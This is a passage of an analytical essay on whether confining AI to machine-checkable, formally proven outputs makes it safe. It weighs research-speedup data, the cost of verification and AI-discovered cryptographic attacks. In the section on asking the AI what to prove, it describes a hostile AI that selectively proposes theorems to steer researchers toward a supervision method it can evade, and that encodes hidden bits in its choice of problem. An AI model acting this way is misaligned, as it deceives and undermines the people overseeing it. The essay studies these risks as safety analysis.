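Nobody seems to have published measurements of f for any field, so these are guesses. In mathematics, f depends on whether somebody has already asked the question. For a famous open problem it could be above 90%, although Alpöge still guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis. For MIRI, if Bob's estimate means saving a month in five years, f would be under 2%.

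In software, translating an old program into a safer language might have an f of 80%, because the old program serves as the specification. Building an app for customers who don't know what they want until they see it might have an f of 20%.

Drug development is much less promising. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them in human trials, and certified work on manufacturing controls and trial statistics could replace one year of that work. Then f is 10%, and development takes nine years.

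The share of work that machines can check is hardest to estimate in AI safety research, because the field is so varied. The share could be large for a team that secures data centres, but it is probably small for one that studies how neural networks behave. The second team could certify the code for an experiment and still spend most of its time working out what the results mean.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed project, but people tend to do more of whatever becomes cheap. If verified code cost almost nothing, people would start projects that need enormous amounts of it and very little judgment. Those projects could gain far more from cheap verified code than today's average project would.

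### Where AI's research value comes from now

AI companies have measured how much research AI can do with or without a certificate, which is related to f. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents might not account for all the improvement.

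Success also varied by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

People still supply most of the judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews in which OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra came from humans. But they also said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

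OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* divides research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, and had Claude research and rate how automated each was. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but Claude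 did none of it fully autonomously.

None of these figures measures certified work, and the share of this research with a formal certificate is probably close to zero. OpenAI uses another AI to classify whether its agents succeeded, and Anthropic relies on Claude's ratings of Claude. Mathematics is an exception, where about 42% of the results OpenAI released in October came with Lean proofs.

In OpenAI's figures, agents do best at watching training runs and worst at writing the code that serves a model, which is the opposite of what someone who wanted only certified outputs would hope for. Watching a training run means noticing that something looks wrong, and there is no theorem for that. Serving code is unusually easy to specify, which is why the Keystone project is verifying it, yet agents usually fail to write it unaided. Proofs could help here, since a checker would reject wrong versions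 until the agent produced a right one. But a proof of correctness wouldn't show that the code was fast, which matters a lot when millions of people are waiting for answers.

Uncertified work seems to be speeding up AI development considerably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the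 evidence the evaluators found most informative.

By Amdahl's law, making a project 1.9 times as fast requires making about 47% of it instant. The comparison is loose, because progress on benchmarks isn't the same as finishing a project, but it gives some idea of how much a company would lose by restricting itself to certified outputs. It would need an f of roughly a half to keep up with an unrestricted company, and for research on neural networks f is probably far lower.

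### When checking is the scarce resource

If AI can do far more work than people can check, checking limits how much of the work is useful. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around two costs, the cost of automating a task and the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing drives the first cost down quickly, while human time keeps the second one high. The two costs divide all work into four zones:

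| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI can't do it cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone. A company that deploys unchecked work keeps the profits and shares the risks with everyone else, so competition pushes companies to deploy it anyway.

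A formal certificate can make a task safe to automate at scale when people couldn't check all the output themselves. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 software patches a day and a reviewer can read only 20, or 2% of them. If every patch comes with a proof that it introduces no memory-safety bugs, the reviewer has to read the specification of memory safety only once, and a program checks all 1,000 patches against it. The reviewer still has to read the patches to see whether they are sensible in other ways.

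Companies may want to have a second AI review the first one's patches. If the first AI leaves a serious flaw in 10% of patches and the second independently misses 10% of those flaws, 1% of patches get through with a serious flaw. If the second AI shares all the first one's blind spots, 10% do. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to create false confidence. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anything learned from the first AI's training data.

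The zones are theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how much work falls into each. But the theory fits what Anthropic describes. Its staff have already found that code review holds them up now that Claude writes so much of the code, and they have far more ideas and initiatives than they can pursue.

### Splitting a judgment into checkable parts

One reply is that an AI may be able to prove many parts of a judgment even when it can't prove the whole. For the experiment in which the model lied less after training, an AI could prove that the code calculates the percentages correctly, that no test conversation appeared in the training data and that the statistical test is valid under its assumptions. People would then only have to judge whether the test measures honesty.

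Suppose the conclusion depends on ten independent parts. Nine are each 97% likely to be right, and the tenth, the interpretation, is 70% likely to be right. The conclusion then has a 0.97^9 × 0.7, or 53%, chance of being right. Certifying the first nine parts raises this to almost 70%. That is a real improvement, but certifying them more thoroughly can't raise it above 70%.

So the reply works well only if people can judge the uncertified parts. Christiano thinks they usually can, since flaws are much easier to spot than to avoid. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Checking can be harder than doing, partly because someone producing a design can stick to methods they understand, while the person checking it has to deal with whatever methods were used.

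In one of Wentworth's examples, someone buying a fridge can't write down what would make one the best for them in the long run. If an AI proved that a certain fridge was the best, they couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were right. In another example, 100 workers each make one part of a product that nobody can test before launch, and it fails. The worker who made one connector may never find out whether it caused the failure.

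A reviewer who is unsure can reject the work or ask for a simpler version, so it may be that only the flaws a confident reviewer overlooks do any harm. This is reasonable when the reviewer knows the field, but less reassuring when a customer with vague wishes hires an expert programmer, because the customer may not know which questions to ask. People who supervise an AI much more capable than they are will often be in the customer's position.

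The evidence from 2026 on how easy flaws are to find is mixed. OpenAI withdrew three flawed mathematics manuscripts within a day of publishing them and revised 14 others the same day, which suggests that flaws can be easy to find. But Anthropic estimates that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which the very good engineers who wrote the code had missed. Both examples include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

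People could estimate how many flaws they miss by having two reviewers check the same work independently. If each finds 20 flaws and 10 are the same, there are probably about 40 in total, because the second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one did. Together they have found 30 and missed about 10. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find than others, the true number is higher, and an AI that was deliberately hiding flaws would choose the ones that are hard to find.

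Another of Wentworth's examples is a contractor's C code, which would take the buyer as much effort to specify formally as to write. Claude has since avoided most of that effort by using existing fuzz tests to prove that open-source libraries don't crash, but the buyer would still have to judge whether the code does what they wanted.

Combining separately checked results into a conclusion is also harder outside mathematics. When mathematicians split a theorem into lemmas, the proof checker confirms each lemma and confirms that together they imply the theorem. No comparable check shows that a set of correct facts about an experiment establishes that a model is safe.

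### Trying thousands of questions

Another reply is that judgment matters less when proofs take little effort. A mathematician who can attempt one hard problem a year has to choose it carefully, while an AI can attempt every candidate.

OpenAI's October release, with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, supports this. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If every attempt, including the failures, cost $1,000, the total was about $4 million, or about $11,000 per problem with a result. At that price, nobody needs to predict which 9% of the problems will yield results before trying them all.

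But people had already done much of the judging of which problems were worth solving. Mathematicians usually pose a problem because they think the answer would be interesting, and some of these problems had attracted attention for decades. OpenAI drew on that judgment when it gave the model open problems from most areas of mathematics. It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much further guidance the other prompts contained.

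Alignment researchers have no comparable stock of precise questions, so they would have little to give an AI that can attempt thousands.

Trying everything also leaves some of the judgment until after the results are in. If an expert needs two days to decide whether a result matters and what to do about it, 372 results would take one expert about three working years. Someone also has to check that each formal statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had confirmed this for any of the roughly 156 results with Lean proofs.

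Trying many ideas is riskier without a proof checker. If researchers test 1,000 useless ways to make models honest, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about 50 will look good. The more methods an AI tries, the more misleading successes people have to sort through. Failed proofs don't accumulate this way, because a sound checker rejects them all. When certified work takes little effort to produce, people can therefore safely have an AI try a huge number of questions, as long as they can recognise a useful answer.

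### Keeping the judgment and delegating the rest

The simplest reply is that people can keep choosing the questions while AI does everything else. Anthropic describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5% of the time and everything else becomes instant, research becomes 20 times faster, even if AI never acquires good judgment.

But that figure counts all the work AI can do, including work it can't certify. Suppose people spend 5% of the time on direction, and AI can do 35% of the work with a certificate and the other 60% only without one. An unrestricted AI then allows a 20-fold speed-up, while one restricted to certified outputs allows only 1/0.65, or about 1.5-fold. The reply is therefore a much better argument for using AI in research than for restricting it to proofs.

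Even the 20-fold figure is probably too high, because experiments take time and computing however quickly people and AI work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labor has to become about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double in speed. The title refers to a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, whose median estimate was that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. Such surveys are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to the report's staff survey, partly because people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

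Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating. This counts against the idea that human judgment will soon become such a bottleneck. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where judgment matters least.

People may also become worse at judging research once they no longer do it themselves. Catalini and colleagues point out that experts learn to spot mistakes through years of routine work, which AI is now taking over. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, cites research showing that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. If companies stop training beginners, they may run out of people who can check what AI produces.

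People may not want to keep making these judgments themselves if AI becomes better at them. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

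On these figures, the April model would beat the researchers overall only if the researchers went wrong in more than about two-thirds of all moments, which seems unlikely. But the trend is upward, and if it continues, companies will be under pressure to let AI choose the direction as well, without a certificate showing that it has chosen well.

### Asking the AI what to prove

As a compromise, the AI could suggest theorems and then prove them. The theorems it proved would be true, but people would still have to trust its reasons for suggesting them.

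Suppose researchers are comparing two methods of supervising a powerful AI. Twenty relevant theorems are feasible to prove, and ten of them favour each method. A hostile AI suggests only the ten that favour the method it knows how to evade. All ten proofs pass the checker, and the researchers reasonably conclude that this method is better. Although they accepted nothing without proof, the AI determined their choice by leaving out the other ten theorems.

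The AI could also hide information in its choice of theorem, as it could in its choice of delivery route. Picking one problem from a list of 4,000 can convey about 12 bits, compared with one bit for proving a problem that people picked. Without a list, the AI can also invent the definitions, which was Bob's worry about tiling agents.

People could reduce the danger by writing down what they want to know about both methods before consulting the AI, then asking it to try the same ten questions about each. They could also ask a second AI, ideally from a different developer, for the theorems that count most strongly against the first AI's suggestion. These precautions work less well if the two AIs share blind spots or cooperate, and they don't help if people overlook a question that neither AI chooses to mention.

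Bad advice about what to prove is a small danger in pure mathematics, because a badly chosen theorem mostly wastes time. People already rely on AI a little to judge which problems matter. Leech and colleagues judge the importance of OpenAI's results partly by noting that 90 of them are on an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems. If that ranking is poor, some mathematicians will spend a few weeks reading about the wrong problems. The stakes are higher in safety research, where a poor or dishonest AI ranking could lead researchers to spend years proving true theorems about something other than the main danger.

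## Harmful artifacts that pass verification

A true theorem about the wrong question mostly wastes time, but a certified output can also do harm if someone specifies something harmful. The proof shows only that the output meets its specification.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that encrypts every file on a disk, never crashes, and lets nobody read the files without the key. An AI writes the program and a proof that it meets these requirements, and the hospital uses the program to protect patients' records. Then a criminal gets a copy, breaks into another hospital's computers, runs the program there and demands a ransom for the key. The checker would correctly accept the program in both cases, because the program meets the requirements in both.

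Weapons can also pass verification, because a proof that a system reaches a desired state doesn't depend on who chose that state. A Lyapunov function can show that a drone settles at the height its operator wants, and similar mathematics can show that a missile closes in on its target.

Proofs would help some attackers more than others. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies can tolerate a program that crashes at a tenth of them, while an army might pay a lot for a guarantee. Certificates would also make harmful programs easier to sell. The buyer of an illegal program normally has to worry that the seller is lying about what it does. A certificate reduces that worry, just as it lets people accept a program from an AI they don't trust.

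### Exploits that check themselves

An exploit, which uses a flaw to break into a system, doesn't need a formal proof because a successful run shows that it works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. To check it, the researchers can choose a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. If the key has 128 bits, the chance of a lucky guess is one in 2^128.

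Claude also found an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack works on seven of the ten rounds that AES-128 uses to scramble a message. It is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one, but nobody can run it because the attacker would need to have about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. Claude took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

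The attacks that are easiest to check are often the ones that work in practice. This undermines the hope that accepting only machine-checkable outputs will keep AI harmless. The rule would prevent an AI from advising a minister about a treaty but could let it supply a working exploit. Requiring formal proofs wouldn't help much, since "this input makes the program reveal the password" is easy to formalize.

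### Attacks on encryption

The clearest documented cases from 2026 are in cryptography. A year before Anthropic published its results in July, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. The most important result concerned HAWK, a message-signing method that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate in a competition run by the American standards agency NIST. Claude found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, with occasional human guidance. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

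HAWK's designers withdrew it after Claude found an attack on it, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack protected people who might otherwise have relied on it. If Claude had found the same attack ten years later, with HAWK in use, the attack would have been just as correct but would have put its users in danger.

Other work of this kind has helped defenders too. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that the authors' company used its AI to find seven bugs in an experimental encryption library from Cloudflare, all of which now have fixes. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) tested five models on a range of schemes, and the new discoveries included an error in a published security proof.

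On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems. Three support the security of encryption that relies on these problems. The fourth gives a way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind two NIST standards, one of which helps protect about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The papers came with Lean proofs, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the written ones.

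The attack is another galactic algorithm. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The attack gains its advantage as a quantity called n grows, but the standards fix n at 256 and increase security by adding components instead. The panel expects people to improve the attack, but nobody knows whether it will ever become practical.

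### Harmless results that combine

CIRG also mentions attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis against structured lattices. The attacks don't need a quantum computer, but they are only slightly faster than exponential time. The refutation was a purely theoretical result about 3-SAT that didn't involve ciphers, yet it became part of an attack within weeks.

A reviewer who approves results one at a time can easily miss dangerous combinations. A thousand certified results form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and any of these might be dangerous even if each result is harmless alone. The same applies to software. One customer might ask for a program that stops drones from colliding, and another for a program that recognises a certain kind of vehicle. Both programs have many peaceful uses, but someone who has both is closer to having a weapon.

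### Knowledge that nobody can take back

A dangerous idea is harder to contain than a dangerous file, because deleting the written copies doesn't make people forget it. According to RAND, a technique for improving AI usually isn't in any single file, unlike a model's weights. It is spread over code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass it on. A method for breaking a cipher is similarly hard to contain. Slowing down an outgoing link can stop a thief from copying a trillion-parameter model, but it does little to protect an idea that fits in a paragraph.

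Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to keep such ideas secret. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each company had discovered on its own, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people thought. The problem lies in the mathematics, so fixing a program won't remove it. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the public was in no immediate danger and NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. They also plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

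Three days earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Keeping a code-breaking method secret gives others time to change their encryption. It does less to protect messages that a spy has already recorded, because the spy can keep them until the method becomes known.

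### Proving that a dangerous result exists

A zero-knowledge proof should be ideal here, since the discoverer could convince everyone that the danger is real without telling them how to cause it. Google tried this in March 2026. Its quantum computing researchers had found an algorithm that could break a common form of encryption with only 1,175 logical qubits (units of quantum information protected against errors). Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. Google wanted people to upgrade quickly, so it published a proof that it had the algorithm and kept the algorithm itself secret.

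In April the security company Trail of Bits published a zero-knowledge proof that beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company did this by exploiting memory-safety and logic bugs in Google's proving program, not by finding a better algorithm. One false claim that passed the check was that the attack needed none of the basic logical operations it is made of. Google fixed the program, and its scientific result still stands. But Bischoff reports that the algorithm itself remained secret for only a few days.

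Better software would prevent the forgery, but even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that the result is possible. Suppose a rival could spend £10 million looking for an attack worth £100 million to it. If it thinks the search has a 5% chance of success, the expected return is £5 million, so it doesn't search. If it learns that someone else has succeeded and raises its estimate to 50%, the expected return rises to £50 million.

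If an attack is practical to run, a company can demonstrate it more simply. Outsiders publish a puzzle that only the holder of a secret key should be able to solve, and the company solves it. This shows that the attack works without revealing how. It wouldn't be possible for an attack that still takes too much computation to run, which may be true of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret.

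### Adding "does no harm" to the specification

One remedy is to require a proof that the output is harmless as well as correct. This works for some narrow harms. Suppose a photo editor can make 40 kinds of request to the operating system, and six of them use the network. The proof must also show that the editor never makes any of those six, whatever its input. People designed the operating system and can list its requests exactly, so the proof doesn't need a model of the outside world. But the editor then can't share a picture or download an update. Engineers would also have to restrict where it saves files, in case another program uploads them.

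Whether a program "does no harm" depends on how it is used. The hospital and the criminal were using the same encryption program, so a checker that examines only the program cannot allow one use and forbid the other. The two uses differ in whose files are encrypted and who has the key. To prove anything about that, engineers would need a world model that includes people.

If that model allowed for everything people might do, as the range does for the town's water use, hardly any useful program would pass, because people can use almost any program to do harm, even a text editor to write a ransom note. If the engineers instead assumed that users obey the law, the encryption program would pass easily, because that assumption already excludes criminal use.

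The remedy isn't available for theorems, since a theorem has no behavior to restrict. Whether a cipher can be broken in 2^38 steps is a fixed fact, so people can avoid the harm only by not asking the question or not sharing the answer.

### Deciding who may ask

One way to avoid harmful artifacts is not to ask AI for them, and OpenAI has reportedly tried this. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. The instruction covered models that only employees can use. The fields Chen warned about included factoring whole numbers, which mathematicians studied for centuries before anyone based encryption on it, so a ban also stops a lot of harmless mathematics.

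A ban also deprives defenders of warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI say that testing their models on cryptography finds weaknesses early enough for people to respond, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A ban could exempt a small, approved team to do this testing, but that team would then know how to break things that everyone else relies on.

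Formal problems are also hard to screen. Someone who wants to break a code can rewrite the task as a 3-SAT problem, which may look much like one for a school timetable. A chatbot can refuse to help a user who mentions robbing a bank, but a system that accepts only formal statements never receives that information.

### Reviewing results before release

People can also let the AI attempt any problem and then decide what to publish. This went fairly smoothly for HAWK, whose designers learned of the attack in June, the month before the public did. For the lattice papers, Anthropic gave several cryptographers the results on 16 November and published them two weeks later.

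Rumours spread during those two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods on the internet. One of the people Anthropic had briefed posted a hash of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that somebody then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. A hash doesn't protect a title that people can guess, since a computer trying a million titles a second can test a billion in less than 17 minutes. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, didn't see why Anthropic hadn't published once the rumours began, given that the attack was no imminent threat.

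The results that remain secret have caused more trouble. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the government hasn't named the affected algorithms and that the experts who know are apparently sworn to secrecy. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified systems to find and remove several encryption methods. A cryptography engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the flaw might affect a widely used family of elliptic curves. Nobody has confirmed this, but it illustrates the difficulty of warning people, because a warning specific enough to act on also tells attackers where to look.

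Vague warnings can also do harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to understand the announcements. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which could take important systems down. Soghoian adds that earlier disclosure could have avoided the rush if the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was exploiting them. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew, but a reviewer that benefits from keeping weaknesses secret is a poor judge of when to disclose them.

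### Trusting the people who write the specifications

The more a certified output can do, the more the outcome depends on who asks for it. A malicious customer can't achieve much with an AI that can only verify water pumps, but with one that can break the encryption banks use, that customer may be as dangerous as a hostile AI.

Limiting the number of customers helps only up to a point. Suppose 200 organisations can pose any problem they like, and each has an independent 1% chance of misusing the answers disastrously. The chance that at least one will is about 87%. With a single organisation the chance is 1%, but that organisation would have a power nobody else could match, which might make it more likely to misuse the answers.

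One reply is that this is the ordinary problem of governing technology. Governments have long regulated explosives and dangerous germs, with mixed success. They can question people, inspect laboratories and put people in prison. Nobody has equally good methods for an AI that may be hiding its aims, so people would still gain a lot if they no longer had to trust the AI.

The reply seems right as a comparison. Suppose the people have a 95% chance of being trustworthy and the AI has an independent 80% chance. If safety requires both to be trustworthy, the chance of safety is 76% without certificates, and up to 95% if certificates make the AI's aims irrelevant.

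But the restriction can also remove a safeguard. A well-behaved general-purpose AI might refuse to help a criminal, while one that receives only formal problems can't tell who is asking or why. The ordinary methods of government are also slow, as HAWK's reviewers had two years and Claude needed 60 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research, so their restraint may gain only limited time.

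The gain from not having to trust the AI is clearest in replacing encryption, which these discoveries have made urgent. Organisations in a hurry will probably have AI write much of the new code. They will have to trust the cryptographers who chose the standard and the people who wrote the specification. But if the code comes with a proof that it meets the specification, they won't also have to wonder whether the AI left itself a backdoor that the specification rules out.
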